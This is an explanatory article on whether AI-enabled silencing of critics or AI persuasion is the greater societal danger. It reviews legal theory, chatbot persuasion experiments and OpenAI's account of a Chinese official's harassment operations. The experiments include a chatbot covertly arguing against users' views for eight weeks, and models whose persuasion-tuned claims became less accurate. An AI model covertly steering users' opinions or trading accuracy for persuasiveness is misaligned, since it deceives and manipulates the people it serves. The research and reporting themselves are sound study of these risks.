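# Chilling effects versus persuasion as the main danger of AI-driven influence

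## What a chilling effect is and how it differs from persuasion

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or activity because they fear the consequences. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or intends through messages addressed to them. A government, company or private group can use an artificial intelligence (AI) language model to write posts that win readers over. It can also use the model to threaten, smear or monitor its critics, some of whom will then stop speaking in public without having changed their minds.

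Whether chilling effects or persuasion pose the greater danger to society matters partly because they require different defences. Fact-checks and labels on machine-written text may help a reader who is about to believe something false, but they do little for a speaker who knows what is true and is afraid to say it.

Self-censorship, the behaviour that a chilling effect produces, is withholding or softening something one would otherwise say. An influence operation is an organised effort, usually covert, to affect public debate or the behaviour of its participants. A threat model describes who might harm whom, by what means, and how the harm would show. When someone attacks a speaker, the speaker is the target, and the audience is everyone who sees the attack or the target's speech.

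The idea of a chilling effect comes from American constitutional law. The legal scholar Paul Freund used the term in a 1951 article, and the US Supreme Court adopted it over the next two decades, mostly to strike down anti-communist statutes. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney traces this history in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) and gives the 1964 case *New York Times v. Sullivan*, about an Alabama libel law, as a classic example. Justice William Brennan reasoned that if critics of officials had to guarantee the truth of everything they said, they would keep quiet even about true things, for fear that they could not prove them in court or could not afford to try.

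Because of this origin, lawyers have usually tied the concept to the state. Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as a government's action indirectly deterring someone from exercising the right to free speech. That definition excludes harassment by strangers, whether a person or a machine writes the messages. More recent work, such as Helen Norton's 2025 article *Fear and Free Speech*, is broader. According to its abstract, reproduced on LexBlog, people who fear physical harm from another speaker also speak less and speak differently.

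### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

The standard legal account is Schauer (1978), *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. Schauer starts with someone who knows that what she wants to say is lawful. She also knows that statutes can be vague and courts make mistakes, so a court might punish her anyway, with a fine, prison, damages or the loss of a government benefit. Even if she wins, defending herself costs money. A rational person weighs all this and may decide not to speak. Schauer regarded the theory as a "branch of decision theory", and he separated chilling from ordinary deterrence by what the law discourages. A law against fraud is meant to discourage fraud, but it has a chilling effect if it also discourages honest criticism.

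Penney thinks Schauer's account is too narrow and rests on weak evidence. People often do not know what the law is, and psychological experiments suggest that many do not make the calculation Schauer assumed. Reviews of research on criminal deterrence describe its effects as "modest to negligible". This is a fair objection to Schauer's assumptions about the law, but much of the evidence concerns potential offenders and criminal penalties. Someone who receives forty threatening messages that mention her by name can see the risk without knowing any law.

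Penney's alternative is that chilling is a strong form of social conformity. When people are unsure what is safe, they do what they think others would do or what they think others expect of them. Sometimes that means silence. More often, in Penney's view, it means saying something acceptable. Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov had made a related case about surveillance in *The Conforming Effect* (2015). Penney's later book, *Chilling Effects*, whose introduction is *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, names four factors that strengthen the effect:

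- observation, when people know or suspect that someone is watching
- uncertainty about the rules or the consequences
- personal threats, with a larger effect the more closely the threat fits the individual
- the power and authority of whoever makes the threat

The factors add up, so a person who faces both surveillance and personal threats should hold back more than someone who faces only one. Pressure to conform can also lead to more abuse if the group that someone identifies with rewards it.

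Some of the evidence for the theory is behavioural. Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and found that people read less about sensitive subjects. Penney told Hendrix (2026, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*) that such data avoid an old problem, because researchers used to have to ask people what they would have said if nobody had threatened them. Traffic counts record what people did, but they measure reading rather than speaking, and a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself rule out every other cause. Other evidence is self-reported. In a survey of over 2,200 American social media users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy harvested Facebook data, 42% said they had changed how they behaved on Facebook and 25%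 said they were censoring their posts.

Judges have been harder to convince. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed the chilling effects of surveillance as "self-inflicted injuries".

Schauer's and Penney's accounts can both be true of the same person, but they call for different evidence. A researcher following Schauer would look for missing speech. On Penney's account, people might post as often as before but shift towards saying whatever seems safe, which a count of posts would miss.

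### Two threat models

The table compares what an attacker must achieve in each case.

| | Persuasion | Chilling |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour must change? | Members of the audience, who must think, vote or act differently | Speakers, who must stop or soften what they say |
| How many people must the attacker reach? | Enough of the audience to shift opinion, often a very large number | Sometimes only a few prominent speakers, if others see what happens to them |
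| Must anyone believe the message? | Yes, the audience must accept at least part of it | Nobody need accept its claims, but the speaker must expect harm from speaking |
| What would show success? | Opinions or votes that differ from those of similar people who did not see the messages | Softer posts, dropped topics or closed accounts, while private opinions stay the same |

*We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* describes a case that shows how a chilling effect works. Someone used the novelist Stephanie Feldman's photograph and a login to set up a Twitter account in her name, and presented her as a feminist who favoured killing all white men. Strangers sent her threats every day for months, and the impersonator tried to get her fired. Feldman knew the account was false, but she still censored her writing, withdrew from social media and became too frightened to promote a book she had edited.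 Whether the strangers believed the account hardly matters to the result, since their threats were equally alarming either way.

Chilling does involve a change of belief. Feldman came to believe that speaking was dangerous, and a threat has no chilling effect unless someone finds it credible. But persuasion changes a person's view of the subject under discussion, whereas chilling changes her estimate of what she risks by discussing it.

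The number of people an attacker must reach is less certain than the table may suggest. In Schneier on Security's *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech*, Penney and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that most of the students, professors and publishers who have gone quiet in the United States were never individually threatened, and that what happened to a few was enough to silence the rest. Their piece is an opinion essay and reports no measurement of this. They also mention that some people attribute the lack of campus protest to apathy.

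### The case for looking at persuasion first

Early work on language models and propaganda focused on the left-hand column. The most detailed example is Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which grew out of an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts on AI and disinformation. The researchers came from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They defined an influence operation as a hidden or misleading attempt to sway an audience's opinions. This is narrower than the definition above because it leaves out attempts to change behaviour by other means.

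Their model of an attack has four steps. Somebody builds a capable language model, a propagandist gets access to it, the propagandist distributes the text, and the text affects its readers. They called the last step "belief formation" and proposed defending against it with media literacy campaigns and AI tools that help consumers judge what they read. They expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, bring in more propagandists, and make campaigns harder to discover, since investigators often catch campaigns by finding the same text copied across accounts.

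Goldstein and colleagues deliberately left digital repression and harassment outside their scope, though they said they took digital repression seriously. They also acknowledged that an operation can succeed without persuading anyone, by distracting people from an inconvenient story or making them doubt everything they read. In one of their examples, which fits the chilling model better than their own, a network that supported the Tanzanian government filed false copyright complaints against activists' Twitter accounts. The complaints had to fool Twitter, but they didn't have to persuade any Tanzanians.

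Goldstein and colleagues warned that disinformation researchers rely on clicks and shares, which are poor proxies for influence. They are even worse proxies for chilling, because a post that its author decided not to write gets no clicks or shares. An investigator who rates an operation by the reach of its messages could call it a failure even though its targets had gone silent.

### Propaganda that convinces nobody

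Political scientists who study authoritarian states had already found that propaganda can work on people who do not believe it. The clearest test is Huang (2018), *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*. Haifeng Huang uses "hard" propaganda to mean messages so crude that citizens see through them. He argues that states use it to signal their power, because a government that can fill the airwaves with something nobody likes must have a lot of money and organisation, and is probably dangerous to oppose.

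In April 2016 Huang recruited 598 people in China through a crowd-sourcing website and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first read a gushing poem about an inspection tour by Xi Jinping, with a photograph of a slogan promising absolute loyalty. The second read a Cultural Revolution-style editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon and critic of the government. The third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed a television gala that Chinese internet users had widely mocked. A control group read nothing. Huang then asked everyone what they thought of the country and the government, and how willing they were to join a protest, which the survey called a "collective walk", a familiar code word.

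Taken together, the three groups that read propaganda rated the regime 0.188 lower than the control group did, on an index that adds up five items, each scored from 0 to 1. They were also more interested in moving abroad, but their willingness to protest was 0.069 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The gala report had no clear effect on opinions, yet willingness to protest was 0.059 lower among its readers, although that result is statistically weak.

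This is good evidence that an attempt at influence can deter people it fails to persuade. But the effect is small, and Huang measured what people said they would do, once, shortly after reading. The reported results also include no direct measure of how strong participants thought the state was, so the signalling explanation is an inference from the pattern. Not all propaganda works this way. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) attribute the power of subtler material, such as television dramas, to the emotions it arouses.

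Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, divides it into three kinds, which New Books Network describes in *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"*. Fear is the threat of punishment for spreading or reading information, friction is making information slower or more expensive to reach, and flooding is putting out other material to distract, confuse or dilute. Only fear produces a chilling effect in the strict sense. A person who gives up on a slow website, or who misses a story among many cheerful posts, is not afraid and may not know that censorship has occurred. Penney nonetheless counts flooding as a cause of chilling, arguing that people who cannot tell what is true disengage and say nothing. This stretches the concept a long way, since confusion and fear call for different remedies.

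Roberts also explains why the Chinese government does not try to frighten everybody. In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), she says that fear suited a time when only journalists and a few others could reach the public. Now anyone with an internet connection can, and a group that large is "much more difficult to credibly target with fear". Visible censorship may also backfire. The state therefore keeps fear mainly for influential people such as journalists and activists, and relies on friction and flooding for most others. Part of this argument is that frightening people takes officials' attention, which is limited. If AI can find critics and write each of them a tailored threat with almost no attention from officials, that part of the argument weakens, though the risk of backfire remains.

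### When speaking is no longer worth the risk

The effect of cheaper attacks is easiest to see in the simplest version of Schauer's reasoning. Let B be the benefit a person gets from speaking, p the chance that someone attacks her for it, and H the harm the attack would do. She speaks if

B > p × H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 10, H is 100, and an attacker can afford to attack 5 of every 100 people who speak on some subject. Then p is 0.05 and the expected harm is 5, which is less than B, so she speaks. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of each attack to a quarter. The same budget pays for 20 attacks, so p rises to 0.20 and the expected harm rises to 20. She now stays silent, although neither her opinion nor the harm from a single attack has changed.

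She changes her behaviour when p passes B/H, which is 0.10 here. Below that point, extra attacks don't change what she does, so falling costs could go unnoticed for some time and then silence many people with similar stakes at once. At p = 0.20, the people still speaking are those with a benefit above 20, or those whom an attack would hurt less, perhaps because they are anonymous or can afford a lawyer, so they are not a random sample of those who had something to say.

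Attacks that are easy to produce could also become less harmful. If everybody learns that machines write most abuse and smears, an employer may ignore them, and H falls. With H at 40, the expected harm at p = 0.20 is only 8, and she speaks again. Whether AI raises p faster than familiarity lowers H is an empirical question that the rule cannot settle. The rule also treats speech as all or nothing, but people often soften a remark instead of dropping it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) allows for this in a fuller model of dissent and punishment.

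A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how silence can distort a debate. Of 100 people, 60 hold one view and 40 hold the other. If half of the 60 fall silent and everyone else speaks, an observer hears 30 people on one side and 40 on the other. The majority now looks like a minority, with about 43% of the voices, although nobody has changed their mind.

An attacker could produce roughly the same visible balance by persuading about 17 of the 60 to switch sides, instead of silencing 30. Persuasion takes fewer people because each convert leaves one side and joins the other. Silencing is more effective only if people are easier to frighten than to convince, or if an attack on one speaker quiets several more. Silencing also changes no one's opinion at first, so a secret ballot would still come out at 60 to 40. Its effect may deepen, because people who think they are in the minority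 tend to speak less, which researchers call the spiral of silence.

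## How far AI persuasion reaches in experiments

Whether an attacker gains more by frightening people than by convincing them depends partly on how easy people are to convince. In large experiments, AI models have been very good at persuading people who talk with them. The effects are much smaller when the AI has to hide what it is doing, and it is hard to get people to start a conversation with it.

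### Chatbots against champion debaters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) examines what makes a chatbot persuasive. Researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a fixed position on the issue. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

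Compared with the control group, people who talked to a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved 11.8 points towards the position it argued for. The shift was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. These are points on the agreement scale, so a shift of 10 doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message that people read, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Giving the model personal information added only 0.4 points, although many people had feared that AI would win arguments by tailoring them to the individual. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Training aimed at persuasion could add more. In one method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This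 raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best of the instructions, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Finding out whether a campaign would do better with a chatbot than with its own staff requires comparing AI with human persuaders, not only with no persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Participants talked by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The trained or selected human persuaders had an incentive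 to try hard, because the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The table gives the results for political attitudes.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
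| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but did not improve their results by a statistically clear margin. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

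The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

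Some evidence suggests that more claims don't always help. In *Just the Facts (2026)*, a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, halving the length of the conversation and cutting the number of claims by a third made no credible difference. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did make a credible difference. Only 5.7% of people who had leaned towards a conspiracy theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% under the standard instructions. Facts clearly matter in these conversations, but beyond some point extra ones may add little.

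Attitudes also don't reliably predict behaviour. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p over the control group, while the canvassers raised it by about 7p. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and conversations full of information, which change opinions most, were less effective at getting people to act.

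### How quickly the effects fade

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the 2026 team followed up with 2,782 of the people who had discussed political issues, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers gave the charity group another £1 and detected no remaining effect on donations.

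A shift that lasts for months is unlikely to be just people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that loses about six-sevenths of its effect would have to reach voters shortly before an election or talk to them repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions about policy. In a study in *Nature*, researchers assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little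 over two points. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The American shifts were well below those in the British policy experiments, probably because most people already had a settled view of Trump.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which the other side made its case. An everyday assistant that argues for something without telling its users would be more insidious. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

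Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, over eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a question about the policy with two answer options. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

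The covert chatbot probably persuaded less because it had to wait for the policy to come up, while the open conversation was all about the policy. Most people presumably don't ask an assistant about economic policy often. A chatbot that kept steering the conversation towards the policy would have more chances to argue, but its users would also be more likely to notice. The result doesn't prove that people resist an argument because it is covert. In *Just the Facts*, warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, so a persuader seems to lose little by being open about the aim.

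The experiment is good evidence against a scenario in which a chatbot quietly and substantially changes its users' political views over a couple of months. But it covers only one policy, and even an effect of one percentage point could change the answers of about a million people if a chatbot had 100 million users and affected them all equally. Only the company that runs the chatbot, or someone who could tamper with it, could do this, while a propagandist with an ordinary account would have to find an audience elsewhere.

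### Finding people to persuade

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats political persuasion as two steps: a voter has to receive a message (exposure) and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, since the researchers pay people to receive the message.

The Yale-led team first compared chatbots with human persuasion in two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In one, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher. Both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was an AI or posed as a human. In the other experiment, a newer Claude model was no more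 persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

Then the researchers tried to recruit people outside a survey. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting users to talk to the chatbot, and in one version they offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 went on to say at least two things to the chatbot. To estimate what a national campaign could achieve, Chen and colleagues multiplied the audience by the share who talk and by the lasting effect of a conversation, counting each lasting change of view as a vote:

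130,000,000 people × (73 / 8,253) × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 votes

The 130 million are roughly half of all American adults. Fewer than 1 in 100 of them would talk to the chatbot, so a lasting effect of 5 points per conversation becomes about 0.04 points across everyone who saw the advertisement. That could still decide a close race if the votes were in the right places, but it is a tiny shift in national opinion. Although the chatbot is highly persuasive in conversation, its effect per person reached is almost the same as that of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The researchers estimated that a month of those advertisements would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, or 0.05 points per viewer.

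Doubling either the effect of each conversation or the share of people who agree to talk would double the number of votes. A more persuasive chatbot has no effect on the 99% of people who scroll past without talking to it, but AI developers have made more progress on persuasiveness than anyone has on getting people to talk. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the newer ones, unlike the 2025 team's chatbots, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

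The covert experiment's small effect also looks more important when the number of people reached is counted. Out of every 1,000 people who see an advertisement like the Yale team's, about 9 would talk to the chatbot, and a 21-point shift among those 9 amounts to about 2 changed minds. Out of every 1,000 people who use a covertly biased chatbot, a 1-point shift amounts to 10 changed minds. The comparison is rough, because it mixes results from different experiments and the 21-point shift would fade. But it suggests that Velez and colleagues' findings are more reassuring about outside propagandists than about the owner of a popular chatbot.

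The finding that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than advertisements deserves some suspicion. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with YouTube advertisements. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives nearly the same figures from the version later published in a political science journal. For the $100 estimate, Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7 per vote. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole experimental effect would carry over. With more even-handed assumptions, the chatbot could easily be the more expensive option.

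Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterms experimented with AI text messaging as another way to start conversations, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A text reaches people who never clicked on an advertisement, but they still have to reply for a conversation to start. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people in both the United States and the United Kingdom saw outreach that tried to persuade them as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. It also made people in the UK less willing to take part, while the drop in the US was not statistically clear.

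A propagandist can also try to get a false story into tools that people already use. In *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2026, Jessica Brandt describes a fake Russia-linked video that accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Texas Senate seat, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. Spreading a story this way could avoid much of the exposure problem, because people come to the tools with their own questions, but they may not believe the answers.

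### More propaganda, and an open question about its effects

Renée DiResta, one of the researchers behind the 2023 report on language models and influence operations, returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. In DiResta's (2026) assessment, generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it remains an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

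AI has visibly changed how propaganda is produced. DiResta describes Iranian state propagandists who had Claude help them plan the funeral of the Supreme Leader and write the guiding principles for their campaigns. A former editor-in-chief of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, used it to churn out articles. AI plainly speeds up this kind of office work. These cases bear out the 2023 prediction that AI would make propaganda cheaper, but it is as hard as before to show whether readers come to believe it.

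The experiments above also can't show how much AI persuades people outside studies. Their largest effects came from long conversations with paid volunteers, while an article from a propaganda outlet competes with everything else in a person's feed. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. It concludes that success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world.

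That conclusion is too strong. National elections have no control group, so a shift of a percentage point or two could easily go unnoticed. Many exposed operations got little engagement, which fits Tadepalli's view, but investigators may be better at catching clumsy operations than good ones. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes the more defensible claim that being persuasive may be easier than turning that ability into real influence.

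### Weak persuasion doesn't prove strong silencing

Even if covert campaigns persuade few people, it doesn't follow that silencing is the greater danger, because tests of how well arguments work don't measure how well threats work. An operation too obscure to convince anyone may fail to scare anyone for the same reason, in which case both threat models would have overestimated it.

The persuasion research gives two indirect reasons to think silencing could work, though neither shows that targets actually stop speaking. First, an attacker can write directly to a particular journalist and doesn't need 130 million people to see an advertisement. Second, personal detail added less than half a point to AI's power to persuade, but it could add far more to a threat if Jonathon Penney is right that threats chill more when they fit the individual closely.

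To measure silencing, researchers would need to compare people who were attacked with similar people who were not, and see who went on to say less. They can randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues about tuition fees, but no ethics committee would let them randomly expose people to death threats. Evidence on silencing will therefore tend to come from surveys, individual cases and records of behaviour before and after an attack. This makes the two dangers hard to compare, because good experiments have lowered the estimates of covert persuasion, while silencing has not been tested as rigorously.

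AI influence that fails to persuade people can have effects other than fear. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. A person who has become less confident in her opinion might say less about it without being afraid of anyone, and from the outside her silence could look just like a chilling effect. Other operations use many fake accounts to try to create a synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement.

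Russia's influence operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about, according to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The article introduces an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose team followed invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. A Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had spread the stories. Someone who looks one up has given the campaign her attention, even if she doesn't believe the story and nobody has silenced her.

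## China's campaign to silence critics, seen through a ChatGPT account

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user connected to Chinese law enforcement, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes what the company's investigators read there. The user described "cyber special operations" whose targets included people inside China, dissidents abroad and a Japanese politician. Many of these operations aimed to make particular people stop talking, unlike the Russian campaign that spread stories about Zelenskyy, which needed the public's attention.

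Transnational repression is a state's effort to silence critics who live abroad. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, and its media partners have interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted for criticising the government. Most evidence of such repression comes from victims, but the ChatGPT account provides evidence from someone involved in carrying it out, who was writing up the work.

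### What the user asked for

The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports. Lyngaas writes in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the user treated the chatbot like a diary. OpenAI's investigators could read the drafts, and then searched the internet for traces of what the drafts described.

The user had no obvious reason to mislead OpenAI, but officials often exaggerate when they describe their own unit's work. The user also recorded that most of the unit's posts drew little attention, so the reports were not all boasting. Readers also depend on what OpenAI chose to publish, and OpenAI competes with the Chinese companies whose models the user named.

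One request went beyond editing. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help in planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan had six parts:

- spreading negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents
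- stirring up complaints about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from China
- posting positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user came back wanting help with the wording of a status report on the same campaign, which was now under way. The report included five of the six themes but left out Inner Mongolia, the subject that had started the quarrel.

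The refusal therefore denied the operators ChatGPT's help without stopping them, and they may have had other models to use. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, language models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. All three are open-weights models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer can neither see what users ask nor block them. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, the Takaichi campaign probably used Chinese models of this kind, but OpenAI's investigators wrote only that it seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

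### The scale and the tactics

The user claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on influence operations, and mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. If ten other provinces had teams of the same size, the total would be over 3,000, though OpenAI said only that there were "at least hundreds". The user also said the operators had thousands of accounts and had made millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands across more than 300 foreign platforms.

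The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics. Most of those that OpenAI described had one of four purposes:

- to put pressure on the person, through abuse, disturbing private messages, false rumours and the publication of personal details
- to turn a platform's rules against the person, through false complaints that sometimes came with fabricated evidence
- to impersonate dissidents, so that people could not find the real ones, or to impersonate officials, so that a threat looked genuine
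- to put pressure on the person's family, or on an employer or landlord

Pressure on relatives is especially hard to resist. Under the rule from the first section, a person speaks if the benefit is greater than p × H. Most online abuse raises p, the chance of an attack, but a threat to someone's parents raises H, the harm, even for a critic who lives abroad and has little to fear for herself. The user wrote that plain-clothes officers had put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures online.

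Operators also used tactics that did not rely on fear. They flooded critical conversations with irrelevant or pro-government posts, much as Margaret Roberts described. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, has alleged flooding on a far larger scale. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* (2026) reports that Bier said the Chinese government buries Chinese-language search results under pornographic advertising during unrest, and that X believes the government controls 5 to 10 million accounts.

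In OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, Sasha Baker, who heads the company's national security policy, called the abuse of platform rules in this case "not persuasion in the traditional sense" but "the weaponization of platform governance". In Baker's view, people should judge Chinese influence operations less by likes and retweets than by institutional capacity (the provincial teams, the hundreds of operators and the routine paperwork).

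Baker is right about the complaints. Like the false copyright claims against Tanzanian activists, they don't need to persuade any reader. But they don't fit the chilling model well either. If X restricts someone's account, that person may be as willing to speak as before but have fewer readers, which is closer to what Roberts calls friction. Capacity is also a poor substitute for likes as a measure of harm, because it measures how hard the operators tried. And the Takaichi campaign was a conventional attempt to change people's opinion of a politician.

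### A smear campaign with four views

That campaign failed by ordinary standards. The user's status report listed hashtags, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found the phrase in posts from late October 2025 onward on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. It appeared with cartoons that attacked Takaichi over alleged far-right connections or criticized American tariffs. A more idiomatic version followed in November, perhaps because someone noticed that the original sounded odd in Japanese.

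The most popular YouTube video that the investigators checked had four views by 28 November. The best-performing cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views, and the posts on X typically got no reaction. The investigators probably missed some of the campaign, because the platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, by the user's count. Takaichi became prime minister anyway and later won a landslide election.

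The unit's overall results were not much better. The user said in one update that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

Those figures are close to a complete failure for a campaign against a prime minister, which had to reach Japanese voters. They are much less informative about attacks on dissidents, because a threatening private message has to reach only one person. They can't show whether the same operators succeeded in frightening anyone.

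### What the investigators could match

The user claimed success against dissidents, writing that some had lost followers, some had become less active, and some had given up entirely. OpenAI's investigators said that such claims "should not be taken lightly", given the accompanying physical and psychological harassment. But they did not name anyone who had given up, so outsiders cannot check whether these people exist or why they stopped.

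The table compares some of the user's more specific claims with what OpenAI found in public.

| Target | What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Hui Bo, a critic who posts on X | Thousands of complaints led X to restrict his account, and dozens of lookalikes hid it from searches | X had restricted the account by 29 November 2025, and lookalikes appeared in search results in its place |
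| Jie Lijian, an exiled activist | Operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone | False news of his death spread online in August 2023 |
| More than 20 dissidents | A website published sensitive personal information about them | A website with the name that the user gave, which OpenAI had already linked to a Chinese influence operation |
| A pro-Taiwan account on X | More than 50 fake accounts attacked it, and operators sent its owner terrorist images | The account was still active on 30 November 2025, and outsiders cannot see its private messages |
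| An unnamed dissident, apparently in the United States | Operators posing as US immigration officials warned that the dissident's public statements had broken the law | No public evidence |

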